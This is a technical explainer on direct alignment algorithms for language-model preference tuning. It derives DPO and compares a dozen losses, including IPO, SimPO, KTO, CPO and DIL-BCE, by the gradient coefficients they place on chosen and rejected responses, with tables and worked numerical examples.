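# How direct alignment algorithms differ: gradient coefficients, pairwise and pointwise losses, and reward scaling

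## Preference pairs, likelihoods and the losses being compared

Direct alignment algorithms are methods for fine-tuning a language model on human preferences. Each training example contains two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. The methods spread from 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model on such comparisons and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these methods, DPO. Dozens of alternatives followed, and most change little more than the loss function, the formula that training minimizes.

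### Pairs and likelihoods

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (w for "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (l for "loser"). The labels are relative, so a rejected response need not be bad. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) built pairs for machine translation from three versions of each sentence: a human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by their own model, ALMA. Two automatic quality models scored all three. The highest-scoring translation became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, even if it was a good translation with a small flaw. Training on a fixed collection of such pairs is called offline training. The online methods that Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) survey in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* keep adding new responses during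 training.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$z=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The log-likelihood of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to its $n$ tokens. We write it as $z_w$ for the chosen response and $z_l$ for the rejected one. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 give a likelihood of 0.09 and a log-likelihood of about −2.4. No token can add a positive number, so long responses end up with very low totals. For example, 200 tokens at probability 0.5 each come to about −139. Some losses therefore divide the log-likelihood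 by $n$.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate given answers by minimizing $-z$ on them. Developers usually run SFT first and keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood gives the reference-adjusted log-likelihood,

$$\tilde z = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

which is zero when preference training starts from the reference model and afterwards measures how far training has moved that response up or down.

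### Deriving DPO

To learn from comparisons one needs a link between the quality of two answers and the chance that a person prefers one of them. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

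The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of −2 gives 0.12. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it.

RLHF looks for the model that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

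The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets its price. Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model according to reward,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL term is best at zero, so the optimum is $\pi=\pi^*$.

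That solution is useless as it stands, because nobody can sum over all possible responses to get $Z(x)$. What Rafailov and colleagues did was to solve the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only $r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the same $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. Putting the trainable model in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the probability of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss for one pair:

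$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\tilde z_w-\beta\tilde z_l\big)$$

The loss no longer requires a reward model or sampling, but the cancellation depends on taking a difference between two responses to the same prompt. For a single response, $\beta\tilde z$ equals the true reward only up to an unknown offset that varies by prompt, and this offset remains in a loss that scores each response separately.

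### Gradient descent and the likelihood gradient

The gradient of a loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent repeatedly takes small steps in the opposite direction. The likelihood gradient is the gradient of a response's log-likelihood, $s_w=\nabla_\theta z_w$ for the chosen response and $s_l=\nabla_\theta z_l$ for the rejected one. A small step along $s_w$ makes the chosen response more probable, and a small step against $s_l$ makes the rejected response less probable.

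Most of the losses here depend on the parameters only through $z_w$ and $z_l$, since the reference model stays frozen. The chain rule then fixes the form of the update, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write as

$$-\nabla_\theta L=d_w\,s_w-d_l\,s_l,\qquad d_w=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_w},\quad d_l=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_l}.$$

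The coefficients $d_w$ and $d_l$ are plain numbers, and they carry everything that the choice of loss contributes to the step.

The model uses the same parameters to compute the likelihoods of both responses, so a training step meant to change one usually changes the other too. In a pilot experiment in *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. The log-likelihood of the rejected responses rose as well.

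### Twelve losses in one notation

The table gives each loss for a single pair, leaving out constants that do not affect training. Besides $z$ and $\tilde z$, it uses the token counts $n_w$ and $n_l$ of the chosen and rejected responses, and the log-odds $o=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is a probability for the response. A response's reward score is $z$, $z/n$, $\tilde z$ or $o$, depending on the loss. The margin is the chosen score minus the rejected score. $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, and $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are settings the developer picks.

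| Loss | Formula for one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\tilde z_w-\beta\tilde z_l)$ |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | $\big(\tilde z_w-\tilde z_l-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ |
| SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration) | $\max(0,\ \delta-z_w+z_l)-\lambda z_{\text{target}}$ |
| CPO (contrastive preference optimization) | $-\log\sigma(\beta z_w-\beta z_l)-z_w$ |
| SimPO (simple preference optimization) | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\tfrac{z_w}{n_w}-\beta\tfrac{z_l}{n_l}-\gamma\big)$ |
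| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | $L_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w-o_l)$, with $p=e^{z/n}$ |
| ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) | $L_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w)-\lambda\log\sigma(-o_l)$, with $p=e^{z}$ |
| KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) | $-\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(\tilde z_w-k))-\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(k-\tilde z_l))$ |
| NCA (noise contrastive alignment) | $-\log\sigma(\beta\tilde z_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta\tilde z_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta\tilde z_l)$ |
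| Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) | $-\log\sigma(\tilde z_w-\tilde z_l)+\big(\tilde z_w-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2+\big(\tilde z_l+\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ |
| APO-Zero (anchored preference optimization) | $-\sigma(\beta\tilde z_w)+\sigma(\beta\tilde z_l)$ |
| DIL-BCE (an imitation-learning loss) | $-\log\sigma(\tilde z_w)-\log\sigma(-\tilde z_l)$ |

The NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero formulas follow *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026). For DIL-BCE, this report uses the formula whose derivatives match the coefficients that Chen and colleagues list.

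Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) published *SLiC-HF* in the same month as DPO and with much the same aim. They wanted to avoid proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, which keeps extra networks in memory and samples from the model throughout training. The SLiC-HF loss has two terms. The first compares the two responses and is zero once $z_w$ exceeds $z_l$ by $\delta$. The second holds the model near its fine-tuned starting point. The target in this second term can be an answer from the SFT data or the best-ranked of the model's own samples, so it need not be $y_w$. Later comparison papers generally write $y_w$ there, which is simpler but hides the third likelihood gradient that a different target adds to the update.

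IPO addresses overfitting. Most pairs are labeled only once, so the chosen response wins every recorded comparison, and the Bradley-Terry model can match that only with an infinite reward gap. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) work through a case with two responses, where the reference model gives each a probability of one half and one response is always preferred. DPO's optimum puts all the probability on the preferred response, however large $\beta$ is. IPO's squared error has a finite target for the margin, so its optimum gives the preferred response a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.62 at $\beta=1$.

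Several groups mainly wanted to remove the reference model, which takes up memory and needs its own pass over the data. For CPO, Xu and colleagues replaced it with a uniform model, which gives every response the same probability and so cancels from the DPO loss, and then added an SFT term. They also argued that imitation limits a translation model to the quality of its human examples. One of their automatic judges rated ALMA's translations into English above the human version 73% of the time. They intended CPO to teach the model to reject translations that are adequate but not perfect.

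Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) objected in *SimPO* that DPO optimizes a score that isn't used when the model generates text. Generation roughly follows the average log-likelihood per token. In their DPO runs, when DPO's reward ranked a pair correctly, this average also ranked it correctly only about half the time. SimPO therefore trains on the average directly, and $\gamma$ sets the margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one.

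ORPO also removes the separate SFT stage. It adds a mild penalty on the rejected response to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with a weight $\lambda$ that Hong and colleagues set between 0.1 and 0.25 in their larger runs. ASFT keeps the single stage but drops the comparison between the two responses. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *ASFT* that Bradley-Terry losses lower the probability of the rejected response faster than they raise that of the chosen one. Because $\sigma(o)=p$, ASFT's alignment terms reduce to $-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)$. Wang and colleagues write $\beta$ for the weight that the table calls $\lambda$, but in the table $\beta$ multiplies the reward score, except in IPO and Cal-DPO, where it sets the target $\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$.

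*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) learns from single responses marked good or bad, which are cheaper to collect than preference pairs. It borrows from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO that point is $k$, in principle the KL divergence between the current model and the reference model. In practice the code estimates $k$ by matching each prompt in a batch with another prompt's response, averaging $\tilde z$ over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. No gradient flows through $k$.

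Comparison papers misstate KTO more than the other losses. The coefficients that Chen and colleagues give for it leave out the reference point $k$, yet in a test by Ethayarajh and colleagues, removing $k$ lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, by 4.0 points. Meng and colleagues keep a reference point but print the rejected term with a plus sign. As printed, their version would train the model to make rejected responses more likely.

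The last four losses in the table depend on each response's likelihood relative to the reference model, not just on the gap between the two responses. In NCA, the two terms for the chosen response balance at $\beta\tilde z_w=\log 2$, which gives that response a level to settle at. Cal-DPO keeps a DPO-style comparison and adds a target for each response. APO-Zero pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and the gradient for each shrinks as its likelihood moves far from the reference model's. DIL-BCE is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, with the chosen response as the "yes" case. Chen and colleagues trace its derivation to imitation learning, where a model learns by copying demonstrations.

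In this notation, small changes turn one loss into another. CPO without its SFT term is DPO with a uniform reference model. DIL-BCE and the alignment part of ASFT are the same function applied to different reward scores. KTO with $k=0$ and $\lambda_D=\lambda_U=1$ is APO-Zero, up to a constant.

The losses look alike, but some papers report large differences in performance. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers, and Ethayarajh and colleagues gained 13.5 points on GSM8K by replacing DPO with KTO. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the methods under one protocol, they found that none clearly beat DPO. It is therefore unclear from these results how the differences between the losses affect performance.

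## Every loss as two coefficients on the same two gradients

The form $d_w\,s_w-d_l\,s_l$ of the update follows from applying the chain rule to one parameter at a time. For a single parameter $\theta_j$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_w}\frac{\partial z_w}{\partial\theta_j}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_l}\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

The factors $\partial L/\partial z_w=-d_w$ and $\partial L/\partial z_l=d_l$ are the same for every parameter, so stacking the equations for all parameters and reversing the sign gives the update.

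In a model with seven billion parameters, $s_w$ and $s_l$ have seven billion entries each, and they depend only on the model and the two responses. The loss determines only the two coefficients that multiply them. The minus sign in front of $d_l$ is a convention that makes both coefficients positive for a loss that pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down.

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives these coefficients for DPO and nine other losses. Chen and colleagues later added losses from density-ratio estimation, a branch of statistics that estimates how much more probable an outcome is under one distribution than under another.

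### From formula to coefficients

Most of the coefficients follow from two derivatives. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the derivative of $\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma'(u)=\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so a change in $z$ changes $\tilde z$ by the same amount. Below, $m=z_w-z_l$ is the raw margin and $\tilde m=\tilde z_w-\tilde z_l$ is the reference-adjusted margin.

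For DPO, $L=-\log\sigma(\beta\tilde m)$. Raising $z_w$ raises $\beta\tilde m$ at the rate $\beta$, and raising $z_l$ lowers it at the same rate, so $d_w=d_l=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$ is the probability of the wrong ranking under the model's rewards, so both coefficients are small when the model already ranks the pair correctly and confidently.

IPO's squared error gives $d_w=d_l=2\big(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}-\tilde m\big)$. Both coefficients are zero at the target margin and negative beyond it, where the update pushes the chosen response down and the rejected one up. (Yuan and colleagues print IPO with the opposite sign, which would drive the margin away from its target.) The two coefficients are equal for any loss that depends on the likelihoods only through $z_w-z_l$, because raising $z_w$ changes the loss just as lowering $z_l$ by the same amount does.

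SimPO compares per-token average log-probabilities, so each derivative is divided by the response's length. Its coefficient ratio is therefore $n_l/n_w$, which depends only on the data and stays constant during training. CPO's SFT term adds 1 to $d_w$ and nothing to $d_l$. In SLiC-HF, the comparison term contributes 1 to both coefficients when $m<\delta$ and 0 otherwise, and the second term adds $\lambda$ to $d_w$ if its target is the chosen response.

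KTO's loss has a separate term for each response, so the two coefficients don't share a margin. Differentiating the terms gives $\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma'(\beta(\tilde z_w-k))$ for the chosen response and $\lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma'(\beta(k-\tilde z_l))$ for the rejected one. The function $\sigma'$ is bell-shaped and peaks at 0.25 when its input is zero, so each coefficient is largest when the response's reward score is near the reference point $k$.

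DIL-BCE belongs to a family, direct imitation learning (DIL), which *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) derives without the Bradley-Terry model. The aim is to match the distribution of the chosen responses. The method estimates the density ratio $q=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}=e^{\tilde z}$ with a Bregman divergence, which measures error as the gap between a convex function $f$ and its tangent line. In the form that *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) gives, and under the assumption that the rejected responses are samples from the reference model, the loss for one pair is

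$$L_{\text{DIL}}=-f'(q_w)+q_l f'(q_l)-f(q_l).$$

Since $q$ changes at the rate $q$ when $z$ changes, differentiating gives

$$d_w=q_w f''(q_w),\qquad d_l=q_l^2 f''(q_l),$$

so the curvature of a single function sets both coefficients. The choice $f(q)=q\log q-(1+q)\log(1+q)$ has $f''(q)=\frac{1}{q(1+q)}$, which leads to $d_w=\sigma(-\tilde z_w)$ and $d_l=\sigma(\tilde z_l)$. These are the coefficients that Chen and colleagues list for DIL-BCE. With $f(q)=q^2/2$ the chosen coefficient is $e^{\tilde z_w}$ instead, which grows as the chosen response becomes more likely. At $\tilde z_w=2$ that is 7.4, against 0.12 for DIL-BCE.

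DDRO also estimates a density ratio, but between the distributions of preferred and unpreferred responses. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, assume that the reference model's output is a mixture of the two. If the mixture is half and half, the unpreferred distribution must be $2\pi_{\text{ref}}-\pi_\theta$ once $\pi_\theta$ has matched the preferred one. Maximizing the likelihood of each response under its own distribution gives, up to a constant,

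$$L_{\text{DDRO}}=-\tilde z_w-\log\big(2-e^{\tilde z_l}\big).$$

The chosen coefficient is always 1. The rejected coefficient, $e^{\tilde z_l}/(2-e^{\tilde z_l})$, goes to infinity as the rejected response's probability approaches twice its reference probability. A 200-token response reaches twice its reference probability if each token's probability rises by only about 0.35%.

Higuchi and Suzuki did see gradient spikes in their preliminary runs, and for their experiments they wrapped each term in a further $\log\sigma$. Leaving aside an extra KL penalty, this changes the coefficients to $q_w/(2+q_w)$ and $q_l/(4-q_l)$, and the second now stays below 1 up to the old breaking point. Chen and colleagues list the coefficients of the simplified loss, not those of the version that Higuchi and Suzuki trained. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*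 (2026) traces the instability to the density ratio, which often diverges. It replaces that ratio with one that has an upper bound, the ratio of the preferred distribution to a mixture of the preferred and unpreferred distributions.

| Loss | $d_w$ | $d_l$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$ |
| IPO | $2\big(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}-\tilde m\big)$ | $2\big(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}-\tilde m\big)$ |
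| SimPO | $\tfrac{\beta}{n_w}\,\sigma\big(\gamma-\beta\tfrac{z_w}{n_w}+\beta\tfrac{z_l}{n_l}\big)$ | $\tfrac{\beta}{n_l}\,\sigma\big(\gamma-\beta\tfrac{z_w}{n_w}+\beta\tfrac{z_l}{n_l}\big)$ |
| CPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)+1$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ |
| SLiC-HF (target $y_w$) | $\lambda+1$ if $m<\delta$, otherwise $\lambda$ | 1 if $m<\delta$, otherwise 0 |
| KTO | $\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma'(\beta(\tilde z_w-k))$ | $\lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma'(\beta(k-\tilde z_l))$ |
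| DIL-BCE | $\sigma(-\tilde z_w)$ | $\sigma(\tilde z_l)$ |
| DDRO (simplified) | 1 | $e^{\tilde z_l}/(2-e^{\tilde z_l})$ |

### One pair under eight losses

In this example, a chosen response of 100 tokens has a log-likelihood of −80, and a rejected response of 200 tokens has a log-likelihood of −200. The reference model gave them −82 and −197. Training has therefore raised the chosen response's log-likelihood by 2 and lowered the rejected one's by 3, so $\tilde z_w=2$, $\tilde z_l=-3$ and $\tilde m=5$. The raw margin is 120.

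The next table gives $d_w$ and $d_l$ for this pair at three moments. "Start" is before training, when both reference-adjusted values are zero. "Now" is the state just described. "Later" is an invented state in which both responses have lost probability, with $\tilde z_w=-10$ and $\tilde z_l=-40$. DPO, IPO, CPO and KTO use $\beta=0.1$, and KTO also uses $k=0$ and sets both weights to 1. SimPO uses $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, and SLiC-HF uses $\delta=1$.

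| Loss | Start | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.050, 0.050 | 0.038, 0.038 | 0.005, 0.005 |
| IPO | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −50, −50 |
| SimPO | 0.013, 0.007 | 0.013, 0.006 | 0.012, 0.006 |
| CPO | 1.000, 0.000 | 1.000, 0.000 | 1.000, 0.000 |
| SLiC-HF | $\lambda$, 0 | $\lambda$, 0 | $\lambda$, 0 |
| KTO | 0.025, 0.025 | 0.025, 0.024 | 0.020, 0.002 |
| DIL-BCE | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.119, 0.047 | 1.000, 0.000 |
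| DDRO (simplified) | 1, 1 | 1, 0.026 | 1, 0.000 |

The middle column is easy to check by hand. For DPO, $\beta\tilde m=0.5$ and $\sigma(-0.5)=0.378$, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.038. IPO's target margin is $1/(2\beta)=5$, which equals this pair's margin, so its coefficients are zero. For SimPO, the average log-probabilities per token are −0.8 and −1.0. Their difference times $\beta$ is 0.4, which is 0.6 below the target of 1. Multiplying $\sigma(0.6)=0.646$ by 2/100 and 2/200 gives 0.013 and 0.006. The DIL-BCE coefficients are $\sigma(-2)$ and $\sigma(-3)$.

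CPO has no reference model, so its loss uses the raw margin of 120. The coefficient on its contrastive term is therefore $0.1\times\sigma(-12)$, or about $6\times10^{-7}$, which leaves almost nothing but imitation of the chosen response. Training did little to cause this, since the raw margin was already 115 at the start, mostly because the rejected response is twice as long. If the chosen response had been the long one, with the two log-likelihoods swapped, the coefficient would stay near its maximum of 0.1 for most of training. So when two responses differ greatly in length, their lengths determine in advance whether the contrastive term has almost no effect or nearly its full effect. The problem should be milder in translation, CPO's original task, because two versions of the same sentence usually have similar lengths.

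In the "Start" column, the two coefficients are equal for every loss that uses a reference model, and also for NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero. Each of these losses also gives all pairs the same coefficient at the start, so their first gradient steps point in the same direction and differ only in size, by a factor of 400 between IPO and KTO. AdamW, the optimizer that Chen and colleagues use, mostly removes this difference because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient.

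After that, the losses soon differ. In the "Later" state, DPO's coefficients are close to zero because the margin is already 30, even though the chosen response is now far less likely than at the start. DIL-BCE pushes the chosen response back up with its maximum coefficient of 1 and does not push on the rejected one. Whether training with a given loss would reach such a state depends on both the coefficients and how $s_w$ and $s_l$ overlap.

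Small differences in implementation change these numbers as much as a change of loss does. Yuan and colleagues note that TRL, a widely used open-source training library, computes IPO with log-likelihoods averaged over tokens. This makes the pair's margin 0.035 instead of 5, and at the same $\beta$ the coefficients are 0.099 and 0.050 instead of zero. Chen and colleagues' formula for KTO omits both $\beta$ and the reference point. It gives coefficients of 0.105 and 0.045 for this pair, a ratio of 2.3, whereas KTO with $\beta=0.1$ gives a ratio of 1.01.

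### What the identity proves

By the chain rule, every differentiable function of $z_w$ and $z_l$ gives an update of the form $d_w s_w-d_l s_l$. Chen and colleagues present this decomposition as revealing that different losses share the same update directions. That is true, but the shared form isn't evidence that two losses behave alike. For example, DPO with the labels swapped trains a model to prefer the worse answer, and its update has the same form, with two negative coefficients.

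Different losses share the directions $s_w$ and $s_l$ only when they are evaluated at the same parameters. Once two training runs have taken different steps, the likelihood gradients of the same pair differ between them. Optimizers such as AdamW also rescale each parameter separately, so their steps are generally not linear combinations of $s_w$ and $s_l$.

The losses therefore differ in how their coefficients respond as the likelihoods change. When the model ranks a pair badly wrong, with $\tilde z_w=-60$ and $\tilde z_l=60$, both of DPO's coefficients are at their maximum of 0.1, while KTO's are 0.00025. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to the KTO gradient fades to zero as its reward score goes to plus or minus infinity, provided its likelihood gradient stays bounded. They regard this as a possible advantage, because a "good" response with a terrible score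 may be mislabeled, but they note that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard but necessary.

One of their experiments comes close to testing the coefficient curve on its own, by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same data with three versions of KTO. The standard version has the bell-shaped coefficient. Replacing $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$ gives a coefficient that keeps rising as an example gets worse, as in DIL-BCE. Replacing $\sigma$ with a straight line gives a constant coefficient. In that order, the three models scored 53.5, 42.5 and 42.0 on GSM8K, and 52.6, 43.2 and 6.1 on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 1.3 points of each other. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset, and each curve might have its own best learning rate. Still, the drop from 52.6 to 6.1 on BBH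 strongly suggests that the choice of coefficient matters.

### Losses that need more than two numbers

KTO fits the form only in part. Its reference point $k$ comes from other examples in the same batch, so the coefficients aren't functions of $z_w$ and $z_l$ alone. If the batch estimate of $k$ were 10 instead of 0, the same worked pair would have coefficients of 0.021 and 0.017 instead of 0.025 and 0.024. The directions remain $s_w$ and $s_l$ only because KTO's code doesn't backpropagate through $k$. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that if SFT on the same good responses came first, the estimate quickly approaches zero. One can then fix $k=0$, which saves computation and makes the coefficients depend only on $z_w$ and $z_l$.

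TDPO, a token-level variant of DPO, departs further from the two-gradient form. It adds a KL divergence between the reference model's next-token distribution and the trained model's, summed over the positions of the response. This sum depends on the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, including those that appear in neither response. On the chosen side, TDPO blocks the gradient of this term, so the term only changes the size of the coefficients. On the rejected side, TDPO doesn't block the gradient, which adds a third vector to the update, as in SLiC-HF with a target other than $y_w$. Chen and colleagues keep the two-part form by counting the KL term as part of $z_l$, so $s_l$ is no longer the gradient of the rejected response's log-likelihood. Methods that weight tokens unequally change $s_w$ and $s_l$ in a similar way.

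With more than two responses to a prompt, the chain rule gives one coefficient per response. If the loss depends only on differences between log-likelihoods, adding the same amount to every log-likelihood doesn't change the loss, so its derivatives with respect to them must sum to zero. With two responses, this means $d_w=d_l$. With three, two coefficients can still vary independently, so a single ratio can't describe the balance among the responses. Chen and colleagues leave this case to future work.

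### The policy gradient on a pair

Reinforcement learning can produce the same form. It raises the expected reward $J=\mathbb{E}[R(y)]$ of responses that the current model samples, and its gradient, the policy gradient, is $\nabla J=\mathbb{E}[R(y)\,s(y)]$, where $s(y)$ is the likelihood gradient of the sampled response. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, rewrite this for pairs. For two independent samples with rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

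$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_1-R_2)(s_1-s_2)\big]=\mathbb{E}[R_1s_1]+\mathbb{E}[R_2s_2]-\mathbb{E}[R_1s_2]-\mathbb{E}[R_2s_1]=2\nabla J.$$

The mixed terms vanish because the samples are independent and the average likelihood gradient is zero: $\mathbb{E}[s]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0$. Swapping the two samples leaves the product unchanged, so we can count each pair once, with the better response first. Each pair then contributes $(R_w-R_l)(s_w-s_l)$, so the policy gradient has $d_w=d_l=R_w-R_l$, the reward gap.

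Zhang and colleagues work on route planning and packing problems rather than language models, so a program can compute the exact value of every solution. They illustrate the difference with two pairs of solutions. In the first, the better solution's reward is 10 higher and the model finds the two about equally likely. In the second, the better solution's reward is 0.01 higher but its log-likelihood is 50 lower. With a factor of 0.05 in place of $\beta$, an ordinary preference loss gives the first pair a coefficient of 0.025 and the second 0.046, while the policy gradient gives them 10 and 0.01. They therefore multiply the preference loss by a weight that grows with the reward gap. They prove that the distance between the resulting update and the policy gradient is at most the average difference in coefficients times a bound on the length of $s_w-s_l$. They add that this does not guarantee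 a higher expected reward.

The derivation doesn't apply to offline training. The mixed terms vanish only if both responses are fresh samples from the current model, and most preference datasets record which response won but not by how much. With fresh sampling, the reward gap doesn't shrink as the model learns, but the model rarely samples a bad response once it has become improbable, so it gets fewer updates from that response. Offline training reuses the same pair however much the model has changed, so the coefficient itself has to shrink to limit the updates.

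Two results from Ethayarajh and colleagues fit this reasoning. If every chosen response gets a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, the gap is always 2, so the policy-gradient formula applied to fixed pairs has a constant coefficient. Up to scale, this is the straight-line version of KTO, which collapsed on BBH. They also trained models on the same rewards with an offline form of PPO. PPO clips its objective, which sets a token's coefficient to zero once its probability has moved far enough from the reference model's in the desired direction. This version did as well as DPO on six of seven models and fell behind only on the largest, Llama-30B. However, no method improved much on SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so only the matches on Pythia-12B and Llama-13B are informative. The PPO and KTO runs also used different models, data and tests, so they don't isolate the effect of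 clipping.

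## What it means to say that two losses are the same

Almost every loss on a preference pair fits the two-coefficient form, so sharing that form is only a weak similarity. Several papers go further and present many losses as versions of one, which can mean four things. Two losses can be the same formula with different settings. They can have the same optimum, so that training would end in the same place with unlimited data and a model able to represent any distribution. They can give the same step, meaning the same update direction from the same parameters. Or they can give the same quality, meaning that the trained models do equally well once developers have tuned each loss. Most of the proofs concern formulas, though people choosing a loss care mostly about quality.

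### Three prompts and one margin

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe a framework, RPO, with two losses that make the difference easy to see. RPO assumes that an explicit reward model $r^*$ has scored both responses. The loss is a distance between the margin that the trained model implies, $a$, and the margin that the reward model asks for, $b$:

$$L=D(a,b),\qquad a=\beta\tilde z_w-\beta\tilde z_l,\qquad b=\eta\,r^*(x,y_w)-\eta\,r^*(x,y_l)$$

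The setting $\eta$ scales the target. One choice of $D$ is the squared distance $\tfrac12(a-b)^2$. Another is the KL divergence between the preference probabilities $\sigma(b)$ and $\sigma(a)$. Differentiating gives $d_w=d_l=\beta(b-a)$ for the squared version and $d_w=d_l=\beta(\sigma(b)-\sigma(a))$ for the KL version. Both expressions are zero only at $a=b$, so with equal $\beta$ and $\eta$ the two losses have the same optimum. They also always push a given pair's margin in the same direction.

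Suppose that three prompts each have a short and a long answer, and that the target margins, measured as short minus long, are −2, −2 and 10. A flexible model can reach all three targets with either loss. But a model that can't distinguish the prompts has to use one margin for all of them. Suppose this margin starts at zero. Leaving out the common factor $\beta$, the squared loss pushes it by −2, −2 and 10, which adds up to 6. The KL loss pushes it by −0.38, −0.38 and 0.50, which adds up to −0.26. The two losses push in the same direction on each prompt, but in opposite directions overall. The squared loss settles at a margin of 2, in favor of short answers, and the KL loss at −0.35, in favor of long ones. Which model is better depends on the measure, because short answers earn more reward on average but long answers earn more on two of the three prompts.

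Two losses can share a step on the whole dataset and still have different optima. On a single pair, DPO and IPO push the model in the same direction until the margin reaches IPO's target, but in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' two-response case, DPO ends with a probability of 1 on the preferred response and IPO with 0.62. If people actually split 62 to 38 and the recorded votes were a fluke, IPO's model matches them and DPO's is badly overconfident. But if users only see the most probable answer, the two models behave identically, so losses with different optima can produce equally good results.

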